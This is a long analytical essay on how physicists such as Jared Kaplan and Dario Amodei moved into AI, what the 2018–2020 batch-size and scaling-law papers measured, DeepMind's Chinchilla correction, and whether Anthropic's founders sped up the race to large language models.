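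钛媒体 describes more recent careers that are a better comparison. Misha Laskin was finishing a doctorate in theoretical physics at Chicago when AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He had become an expert in a narrow area, and even if his research succeeded, he might wait decades to learn whether it mattered. He turned to deep learning, took a postdoc at Berkeley and later worked on the Gemini models at Google DeepMind.

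Jiang Xu, who also has a doctorate in physics, felt he had been born about a hundred years too late, because the simple laws were already known and only hard problems remained. AlphaGo introduced him to deep learning. He taught himself Python, took Ng's online course, found an AI job in Silicon Valley and joined OpenAI a year later.

Both men, much like Kaplan, say that physics was slow, AI was fast, and they wanted to see results within their own careers. Neither gives risk as a reason, and Jiang entered the field through an ordinary job before joining a lab that brands itself as safety-focused. Their accounts make it more believable that Kaplan would have switched without the risk arguments.

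AlphaGo, which drew Laskin and Jiang into the field, complicates the comparison because DeepMind built it, and one of DeepMind's founders had worried about AI for years. If DeepMind counts as safety-branded, its impressive capabilities work brought in physicists who may never have read about AI risk. The causal share also covers the labs' effects, so Laskin and Jiang could belong in it. They would belong less clearly if another company would soon have built something as striking.

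| | Entered AI | Reasons given | Who brought them in | Safety-branded lab by then? | First work in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Late 2014 | Curiosity about intelligence; hope of solving biology | Joined Ng's group at Baidu; no go-between named | Only DeepMind, an awkward fit | Speech recognition |
| Jared Kaplan | Early 2018, part-time | Boredom; slow progress in physics; friends | Amodei | Yes | Machine-learning research that led to the scaling laws |
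| Sam McCandlish | 2018 | Not stated | Kaplan helped | Yes | Machine-learning research at OpenAI, including the scaling laws |
| Jiang Xu | After March 2016 | The easy discoveries in physics were gone; AlphaGo | Nobody named; self-taught | Yes, but his first job was elsewhere | An AI job in Silicon Valley, then OpenAI |

The dates and introductions in these stories are fairly reliable, since other people were there and can correct them, and the dates alone rule out the simple version of Amodei's career. The motives are less certain, because Kaplan was bantering with friends when he said he was bored, and Amodei has told his story so often that he has probably smoothed it. Still, the founders of a company that presents itself as safety-first have an obvious reason to remember a safety motive, so the fact that they mention boredom, friends and curing disease instead is some evidence that risk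 was not their main concern when they entered the field.

These stories can't be used to estimate what fraction of the physicists who considered working on AI went on to do so. Journalists interview Kaplan because Anthropic became enormous, but they don't interview the string theorist who tried machine learning for six months in 2018 and went back to strings, or the one who read *Superintelligence*, applied to OpenAI and heard nothing. A collection of founders' careers would also leave out anyone who became frightened of AI and chose to stay out of it.

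### Whom Anthropic hired first

After founding Anthropic, the physicists recruited more people like themselves. Amodei told Midha why he expected this to work. In a field like biology, where knowledge has built up for generations, he said, a newcomer needs years to contribute anything important, but in a young field that changes quickly, talented generalists can often outperform veterans, and long experience can even get in the way. He saw physicists as people with a lot of raw talent and little experience of AI. He said Anthropic had hired a number of them and had statistics showing that it worked, but he didn't give the statistics. Midha recalled Amodei's strong belief that enough physicists and a few infrastructure engineers in one room could improve faster than bigger and richer teams.

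Anthropic's early staff came from many fields besides physics. In March 2022, when the company had about 35 staff, Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that they included software engineers, machine-learning researchers, policy and operations people, and former academics from physics, neuroscience and ethics. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, she also recalled political scientists and biologists. Staff ran small courses for one another. For example, someone who knew transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, would teach them at several levels. The company also advertised a residency for people with a strong background in a related technical field.

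She said the lab hired outsiders partly because machine learning was still a fairly new field, and taking talented people from related ones expanded the talent pool. Her other reason was that people from different backgrounds approach problems differently. The first reason bears directly on whether the workforce grew, because by her account a safety-branded lab was deliberately recruiting people who were not yet in AI.

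Those recruits probably displaced few others at first. Anthropic had plenty of money from its first big funding round, but Daniela Amodei said it was "very bottle-necked on engineering talent". In 2023 her brother Dario described constant debates among the leadership about whether they were growing too fast to maintain their standards. Anthropic's situation was a lot like Kuhn's picture of Jane Street. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic most lacked people to build the software for its experiments, and many of its best engineers had come from ordinary software jobs. A theorist would have needed some retraining to do that work, though Dario Amodei has said that physicists pick up machine learning very quickly.

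Daniela Amodei thought these early employees shared scientific curiosity and a real desire to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. Some identified as effective altruists and worried most about the distant future, while others cared more about harms that were already appearing. This is an employer's description of its own staff, but it is believable for 2021 and early 2022, when the company was small and obscure and someone who only wanted to work on large models could have gone to Google or OpenAI.

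It is less believable for people who arrived later. Yao Shunyu, who had studied physics at Tsinghua and theoretical physics at Stanford, left a postdoc at Berkeley after two weeks in 2024 to work on Anthropic's Claude models. According to 钛媒体, he thought his physics papers had made almost no difference to the world, and he wanted a field with more openings for young people. He also considered quantum computing, but its main obstacles were experimental, and experiments were not his strength. In AI he could test an idea by training a model. In September 2025 he moved to Google DeepMind, where he could presumably have started if Anthropic had never existed.

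## What the scaling-law papers measured

At OpenAI in 2018, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei studied how many examples a neural network should process before each update to its weights. Over the next two years, they and their colleagues measured how a language model's performance depends on its size, training data and compute. Other labs used the results to decide how large to make their models. Part of the advice turned out to be wrong, and labs that followed it built models several times too large for their compute budgets.

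### How many examples to use at once

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, it makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they were. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, which it finds from the slope of the loss, called the gradient. Calculating the gradient from all the data would take too much computation, so the software makes a noisy estimate from each batch.

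A larger batch gives a better estimate, and a lab can split the batch across many chips working at the same time. But once the estimate is nearly exact, further examples add almost nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where that happens. They approximated the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic curve and calculated how much one step of the best length would reduce it on average:

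improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)

B is the batch size, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale:

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

G is the true gradient, Σ describes how much the gradients from single examples vary around it, and H is the curvature of the loss. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and leaves a simpler version, which the three used in most of their experiments:

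B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The noise scale is the total variance of the gradient divided by its squared length, or noise divided by signal. A batch one-tenth the size of the noise scale gives 9% of the maximum improvement per step, a batch equal to it gives 50%, and a batch ten times larger gives 91%. So the first tenfold increase makes each step more than five times as useful, but the next less than doubles that.

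Over a whole training run, the same reasoning gives a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest steps, and E_min the fewest examples, that could reach a given level of performance. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. At that size, a run takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples, which is a reasonable compromise between saving time and saving compute.

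McCandlish and his co-authors admitted that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", so the case for it depends on the experiments. They trained networks at many batch sizes, retuning the step length each time, on tasks from reading handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. Some of the results, averaged over training, were:

| Task | Simple noise scale | Critical batch size |
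|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 900 | 200 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting text, in tokens | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Compressing and rebuilding images | 2 | 40 |
| Dota 2, one against one, in frames | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The prediction was wrong by a factor of 20 for the image-compressing network and by a factor of 10 for Dota. But useful batch sizes differ between tasks by a factor of about a million, so even a rough prediction saves a lot of trial and error. A lab can also measure the noise scale during a single run with almost no extra computation. In the language models, the noise scale depended on the loss a model had reached and hardly at all on the model's size.

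### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied what determines a language model's loss. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, L, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2.3 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 10%.

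"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" describes training transformers that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters, which turn tokens and their positions into numbers the network can use. The training text came from 20.3 million documents, mostly web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. It totaled about 23 billion tokens, though some runs used as few as 22 million. A typical run took 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens in each batch.

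When only one resource held a model back, the loss followed a power law in that resource:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C is compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. The compute law assumes that the lab divides its compute well between a larger model and longer training.

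A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the exponent is the steepness of the line. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. The same increase in data multiplies it by 0.80, and in compute by 0.89. The parameter law gives a loss of 2.30 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 15 billion, which means the typical probability of the right token rises from 10% to about 14.5%.

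Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters or a million times the compute. But the trends held across six orders of magnitude in parameters, eight in compute and more than two in data, with no sign of levelling off at the upper end. A lab could therefore extrapolate from a series of cheap runs to estimate what a very expensive run would achieve before paying for it.

For a given number of parameters, the shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. LSTMs, an older kind of network, did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Models with a lower loss on the Reddit pages also had a lower loss on books and Wikipedia, by almost the same amount.

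Kaplan and his co-authors then combined size and data in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" sets three requirements for the formula before fitting it. A change of vocabulary should only rescale the loss. With unlimited data the formula should reduce to the law for parameters, and with an unlimited model to the law for data. For large datasets it should expand in whole-number powers of 1/D, because statistical noise usually shrinks in proportion to 1/D. The paper describes the theoretical support for this last requirement as much weaker and relies on the fit, which was excellent except on the smallest dataset.

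The formula gives the amount of text a growing model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in its training text that don't hold elsewhere. The penalty for overfitting depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much text.

### How to spend a compute budget

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a lab that doubles its model has to halve the text. Kaplan and his co-authors found that the best choice followed power laws as well:

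N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a lab with 100 times more compute make its model 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. It also recommended stopping early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. The paper estimated that this takes 65% less compute than reaching the same loss by training a smaller model almost to its limit. It concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

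"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" noted that its laws could not all hold forever. If data grows as slowly with compute as the paper recommended, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. The two predictions cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, although this point is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. It also warned that none of the laws had a solid theoretical explanation, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

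### Images, video and mathematics

Nine months later, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether the laws were peculiar to language. They trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, compressed video, pictures together with captions, and the answers to school-style mathematics problems. The same kind of curve fitted all of them once they added a constant:

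L(x) = L_∞ + (x_0/x)^α

"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" (2020) fitted a model's loss with the formula L(x) = L_∞ + (x₀/x)^α, where x is parameters, compute or data. The paper interpreted L_∞ as the randomness in the data, which no model could predict, and the second term as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Only the second term can shrink, and with ten times the parameters it falls to about 58% of its previous value for images of 8 by 8 pixels, 74% for images of 32 by 32, and 69% for mathematics. The paper could not yet estimate L_∞ for language, even with data from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time.

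"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" found that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7 in every domain, where C is training compute, with individual exponents from 0.64 to 0.75. The paper described this result as surprising and took it as confirmation that most extra compute should go into larger models. It added that none of its runs had reached the sizes at which the rule would imply fewer training tokens than parameters.

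A small improvement in loss can come with a useful gain in ability. On the smallest images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of the estimated limit of about 600 nats per image, so their loss could not fall much further. But when Henighan and his colleagues retrained their 32-by-32 image models to name the objects in photographs, larger models kept doing better at this task even after their original loss had begun to level off.

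In the mathematics experiment, larger models did better on problems harder than any they had trained on, but only because they had learned the training problems better. Large and small models with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

### Why power laws might appear

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offered a geometric explanation for scaling laws. Photographs of a face contain thousands of pixels, but they differ mainly in a few ways, such as angle and lighting. The number of independent ways the data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d. A network has to approximate a smooth function over this d-dimensional space, and Sharma and Kaplan imagined it doing so with small, flat tiles.

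If each tile has side s, covering a d-dimensional space takes about s^−d tiles, and the number of tiles is roughly the number of parameters, N. A flat tile differs from a curved surface by an amount proportional to s². The usual losses grow with the square of this error, so they are proportional to s⁴. Since s is about N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d), which is a power law with exponent 4/d.

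This also explains why the lines stay straight for so long. Halving the width of the tiles takes 2^d times as many parameters. If d is 53, that is about 10^16 times as many, so a small change in resolution covers an enormous range of model sizes.

The theory did well in artificial tests, where one network learned to imitate another and Sharma and Kaplan controlled the number of inputs. It also worked for a simple image classifier. For language, the measured exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they found a dimension of at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. This does not strictly contradict the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent. But a dimension of 90 gives a limit of 0.044, which does not explain the measured 0.076, and their method of measuring dimension becomes unreliable above about 20.

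A year later, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), a collaboration between Google researchers and Kaplan's group at Johns Hopkins, distinguished two situations. In the first, a lab fixes the size of its dataset and keeps widening the network. The loss approaches a floor, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whatever the data. If the lab instead fixes the network and adds data, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the size of the dataset. In the second situation, which is closer to how labs train real models, one resource is effectively unlimited and the lab increases the scarce one. The loss then follows a power law whose exponent is usually below 1 and depends on the dimension of the data.

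Bahri and her co-authors solved a simplified linear model exactly. Suppose the patterns in the data are ranked by importance, and the importance of the i-th pattern is proportional to 1/i^(1+α). A model trained on D examples learns roughly the first D patterns. The total importance of the patterns it misses is proportional to D^−α, so the loss follows a power law. In experiments on real image networks, merging 100 categories into a few broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the structure of the images than on the task.

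Later researchers have not settled on an explanation. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues against treating the two kinds of scaling as separate regimes, because every training run has both a scarce resource and a plentiful one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations for the kind of scaling that matters in practice, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how the theories apply to large language models. The theories help explain power laws, but labs still have to measure the exponents.

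Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about AI risk and with close ties to effective altruism, partly funded both of Kaplan's theory papers, according to their acknowledgments. The funding helped pay a physicist to find out why larger models work better.

### The correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested the rule for allocating compute with larger models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute.

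They began by training each size of model for several different lengths of time and picking the size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave N ∝ C^0.50. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. The loss fell and rose again as models got larger, and the bottoms of these valleys gave an exponent of 0.49. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results, which gave 0.46:

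L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data. The other terms are the loss added by having limited parameters and limited text. For a fixed compute budget C, the number of parameters N that minimises the sum follows N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, the exponent is about a half, and parameters and text should grow at the same rate. A lab with 100 times the compute should then use a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. Under the 2020 rule, it would have used a model 29 times larger and 3.5 times as much text.

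They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run.

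The formula shows that Gopher had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, estimated slightly different constants, 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. With these constants, Gopher's penalty is 0.050 nats for its limited size and 0.132 for its limited text. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, so its total is lower although its size penalty is higher.

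Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became a rule of thumb. GPT-3 had used fewer than two and Gopher about one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio changes with compute only if α and β, the scaling exponents for parameters and data, differ. They are nearly equal, so one ratio can serve for models of very different sizes.

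### Why the two fits differed

Hoffmann and his co-authors attributed the discrepancy mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually reduce it gradually, and a model does best if the reduction finishes when training does. By their account, Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its models and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. This made short runs look worse than they should have, which distorted the comparison between size and data. Hoffmann's team also pointed out that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the relation curves slightly at larger sizes.

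Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different main cause, which was leaving out embedding parameters. This hardly matters for a model with a billion other parameters, where embeddings are only about 5% of the total, but they can make up most of a small model. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has nearly 6 million in total, and one with 10 million has about 20 million. The second model is ten times the size of the first if embeddings are ignored, but only three and a half times the size if they are counted. Leaving them out therefore makes the best size for small models seem to rise much faster with compute than it does.

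To check whether this effect was big enough, they used Chinchilla's formula, in which size grows roughly as C^0.5, to simulate 20 models in the range that Kaplan's team had studied. They then analysed the results without counting embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

They also trained five models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's kind of learning-rate schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation predicts a fall. These models had fewer than 5 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about how schedules affect large ones. The simulation is more convincing because it recovers Kaplan's exponent from Hoffmann's formula by changing only which parameters are counted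 and how large the models are.

This explanation probably works less well for images. Pixels need a much smaller vocabulary than English, so embeddings make up less of an image model, yet Henighan and his co-authors still found exponents around 0.7. Something else about their small models or their training may have raised the exponents.

The error concerned how to divide a compute budget. The finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale still held, and Hoffmann's team relied on it to design Chinchilla.

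### Scaling since Chinchilla

Researchers are still adjusting the formulas. *Skaling* (2026) uses Chinchilla's exponents but combines model size and data as Kaplan's formula does. On one full set of training runs, the combined formula's errors in extrapolating to larger models were about a third of Chinchilla's, though the two did about equally well on the farthest extrapolations. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. Kaplan's explained 50% of the variation on average and Chinchilla's 78%. Part of the gap arose because the fitting software sometimes left Kaplan's constants at their starting values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, since different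 ranges can have different slopes.

Labs also no longer aim only for the lowest loss per unit of training compute, because they have to pay to run the model too, and a smaller model costs less to run. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. Once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it was trained on, running it has taken about as much compute as training it.

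Kaplan and his co-authors had already calculated that a model 0.6 times the ideal size could reach the same loss with 20% more training compute. On that estimate, a lab uses the extra compute once and then needs 40% less each time it runs the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

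Since about 2024, labs have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, and on letting models reason at length in writing before answering. The formulas of 2020 and 2022 cover neither. They predict how well a model guesses the next token of existing text, not how often it solves problems after reinforcement learning or long reasoning. Sharma and Kaplan anticipated in 2020 that their theory would be hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the data change as the model learns, which makes it unclear what the theory's fixed dimension would refer to.

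The earlier work on batch sizes applies more directly because it included reinforcement learning from the start. McCandlish and his co-authors found that the noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that of simple Atari games, but training a Dota player took far fewer than a thousand times as many steps. They suggested that much of the extra compute for more powerful models could therefore run in parallel. If so, a lab with enough chips could train such models without waiting many times longer.

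### How much of this was physics

The papers reflect physicists' habits. Kaplan and his co-authors compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules. They hoped someone would find an underlying "statistical mechanics", as nineteenth-century physicists had done for heat. They took the approach of an effective theory, which describes a system with a few large-scale quantities and leaves out the details that hardly affect them. Here the quantities were parameters, data and compute, and the network's shape was one of the details.

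The mathematics also shows habits from physics. The team decided how its joint formula had to behave in extreme cases before fitting it. Bahri and her co-authors started from an infinitely wide network and calculated small corrections for finite width, and they borrowed a method that physicists developed for disordered magnets. The batch-size paper defines a "temperature" of training, which for small batches is roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size. McCandlish and his co-authors used this analogy to predict that cutting the temperature by a factor of 16 would raise the noise scale by the same factor. It did when they made the cut partway through training, and the noise scale returned to about its old value when they reversed the change.

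But very little of this required a physics degree. Sharma and Kaplan described their theory as an application of textbook ideas from statistics, and Hoffmann's team based its formula on a standard statistical way of dividing up error. Computer scientists had fitted power laws to neural networks before 2020. The 2020 experiments also depended on other people's engineering. According to the paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, while Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford developed the fast transformer code.

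None of the papers tests whether physicists are better at this work than other people. Amodei thinks physicists learn machine learning unusually fast, and the founders recall that physicists were arrogant enough to pursue grand schemes, but these are impressions from people who had reason to think well of their own training. The comparison with the gas law is an interpretation of finished results and does not show how the team arrived at them.

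A preference for simple laws may have contributed to the mistake. Kaplan and his co-authors left out embeddings partly because doing so gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Pearce and Song later identified this choice as the main source of the wrong exponent. Kaplan's team also fitted the loss without a constant for the randomness of language, although they knew that the loss had to level off eventually. Pearce and Song found that this omission also helped distort the relation between compute and loss.

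## Whether scaling would have come as soon without them

A few researchers can have a disproportionate effect if they change what a whole field does. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and a few colleagues may have done this when they helped OpenAI go from a small language model to GPT-3 in about two years. Their effect on the pace of AI was modest if rivals would have built something similar by 2021. But if nobody else would have tried for another five years, they added more capability than hundreds of ordinary hires could have.

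### Who else had noticed

Shane Legg had the general idea of scaling before any of them worked in AI. Around 2001 he concluded that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, so any method that could make use of both would become very valuable. Since 2009 he has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. But DeepMind, which he co-founded, did not build very large language models before OpenAI did, so believing in scaling was evidently not enough to lead a lab to build them first.

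Amodei came to the idea of scaling through his first job in the field. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that Baidu had simply asked his group to make the best speech recogniser it could, with plenty of data and chips. He added layers, trained for longer, and saw the same steady improvement each time. He called this "beginner's luck", because he did not know the pattern was unusual, and contrasted the job with that of a postdoc who has to invent something clever. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, told him that models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean the pattern went well beyond speech.

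Baidu, Amodei's former employer, soon published the pattern without him, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained networks on translation, language modelling, images and speech, and in all four areas error fell as a power law as the training data grew. Better model designs lowered the error but did not seem to change the slope. In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's scaling-law paper, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They fitted a single formula relating error to both model size and the amount of data, and used small networks to predict how larger ones would perform.

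Kaplan and his colleagues added the law for compute, a much wider range of model sizes, and a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. These were the parts most useful to someone deciding how much to spend, though DeepMind later corrected the rule. The other two groups were close enough that somebody would probably have published a usable version by 2021.

Amodei later said he had written up the idea in 2017 in an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever new methods mattered little compared with a few factors, including the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that can scale with all three. An internal memo cannot have influenced rivals directly, and Sutskever already believed much the same. The memo matters mainly because Amodei was soon in a position to act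 on it.

### The decision to build GPT-3

The journalist Karen Hao describes that decision in her book on OpenAI. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams used human preferences to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on something closer to real values, which required a language model good enough for people to talk to. Alec Radford's GPT-1 was too limited, so Amodei's safety researchers joined Radford in training larger models, and the result was GPT-2.

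GPT-2 also helped OpenAI fund its successor. Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI, because he wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about science. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, and it impressed him enough that the $1 billion deal went ahead. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on a single language model.

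Many of his colleagues doubted that this would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Hao reports that a run on a few dozen chips was then considered large. That figure is somewhat low for OpenAI's competitors, since Nvidia used 512 chips for a language model in 2019, but OpenAI still planned to use about 20 times as many.

Three OpenAI leaders helped Amodei win the argument for a large successor to GPT-2. Sutskever wanted to test his own belief in scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted the biggest bet available. With their support, the chips and Radford, OpenAI would probably have built such a model without Amodei, though it might well have been smaller and might have come later.

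### What the rivals did

| Date | Event | Future Anthropic founders involved? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | No |
| December 2017 | Baidu researchers publish power laws in four domains | No |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1 (117 million parameters) | No |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Yes |
| August 2019 | Nvidia trains an 8.3-billion-parameter model | No |
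| October 2019 | Google publishes T5 (11 billion) | No |
| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes its scaling laws | Yes |
| February 2020 | Microsoft announces Turing-NLG (17 billion) | No |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 (175 billion) | Yes |
| December 2020 | DeepMind has trained Gopher (280 billion) | No |
| April–May 2021 | Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announce models of about 200 billion | No |
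| April–May 2022 | Google publishes PaLM (540 billion), and Meta a 175-billion-parameter model | No |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | No; they had left |

OpenAI's rivals were increasing model size before GPT-3, but in much smaller steps. Microsoft's largest model came out three months before GPT-3 and was a tenth of its size.

DeepMind moved quickly after GPT-3 and had a larger model within seven months, but it had already heard the case for large language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo arguing for them. According to Hao, DeepMind then put more resources into them because of GPT-3. So a safety researcher helped bring the idea to OpenAI's main rival before OpenAI had published its scaling laws.

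Other companies could build such models but would not commit many resources to them. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research, urged his division to pool its compute for one giant model. By Hao's account, Google's leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for more compute and had to scrape together their own. Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received even $1 billion for the technology without clearly explaining its use. Huawei's model is evidence that Chinese companies had the skills by 2021, which fits Hao's view that they lacked the conviction.

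### How long the delay might have been

We can roughly estimate when OpenAI's rivals would have matched GPT-3 by themselves from the models they built before it. The largest grew from 8.3 billion parameters to 17 billion in six months. If they had kept doubling at that pace, they would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around October 2021, about 16 months after GPT-3. This estimate rests on only two models, and Nvidia had copied the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, so growth would probably have been slower without OpenAI.

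The answer also depends on whom we remove. The following ranges are judgements, and nobody has measured them:

- If Amodei, Kaplan and their circle had never joined OpenAI, but Sutskever, Radford and Microsoft's money had still been there, a model of GPT-3's ability would have come perhaps 6 to 18 months later.
- If OpenAI had never existed, a product like ChatGPT would have come perhaps one to three years later. Google had the transformer, the chips and the researchers, but its leaders had shown little wish to release such a thing.

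Neither range measures the effect of the risk arguments alone. Without those arguments, Amodei might have stayed at Google and pressed for scale there. Judging by Dean's experience, Google's leaders would have been harder to persuade.

A one-year delay in 2020 might also have left AI less than a year behind in 2026. Chips would have kept improving, so a lab that started late could have scaled up faster. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, thinks this "hardware overhang" was real and that slower progress would have led to a more abrupt jump later. The objection is that GPT-3 and ChatGPT created much of the demand for AI chips, so without them there would have been fewer chips available for catching up. Both effects seem real, and AI would probably have been somewhat less than a year behind in 2026.

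### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race?

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the frontier labs from within the AI safety community, argues that Anthropic's future leaders behaved as "moderate accelerationists" from the start. He describes his case as deliberately one-sided. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Amodei's circle scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, faster than some colleagues wanted.
2. They published their methods and results, which drew competitors' attention to scale.
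3. No other company was ready to do this, so it was not going to happen soon anyway.
4. They meant to get ahead and then take time over safety before release, but OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 within months.
5. They then founded a second company that competed on capabilities, with money and staff from people who feared AI.

He concludes that a ChatGPT-like product came at least a few years sooner because OpenAI existed, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. He thinks the safety community should have refused to help.

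Good evidence supports the first two steps. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the scaling-law paper, and DeepMind changed its plans after GPT-3. Ellen grants, however, that Sutskever officially directed the scaling and that Radford was not part of the safety circle. Anthropic's later policy supports Ellen on publication. The company wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress, which suggests its founders thought publishing could have that effect.

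The third step is only partly right. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google were all training increasingly large language models before GPT-3, and Baidu had already published the power laws. Ellen's point about money and nerve is stronger, because no one at the other companies was willing to devote an entire supercomputer to scaling.

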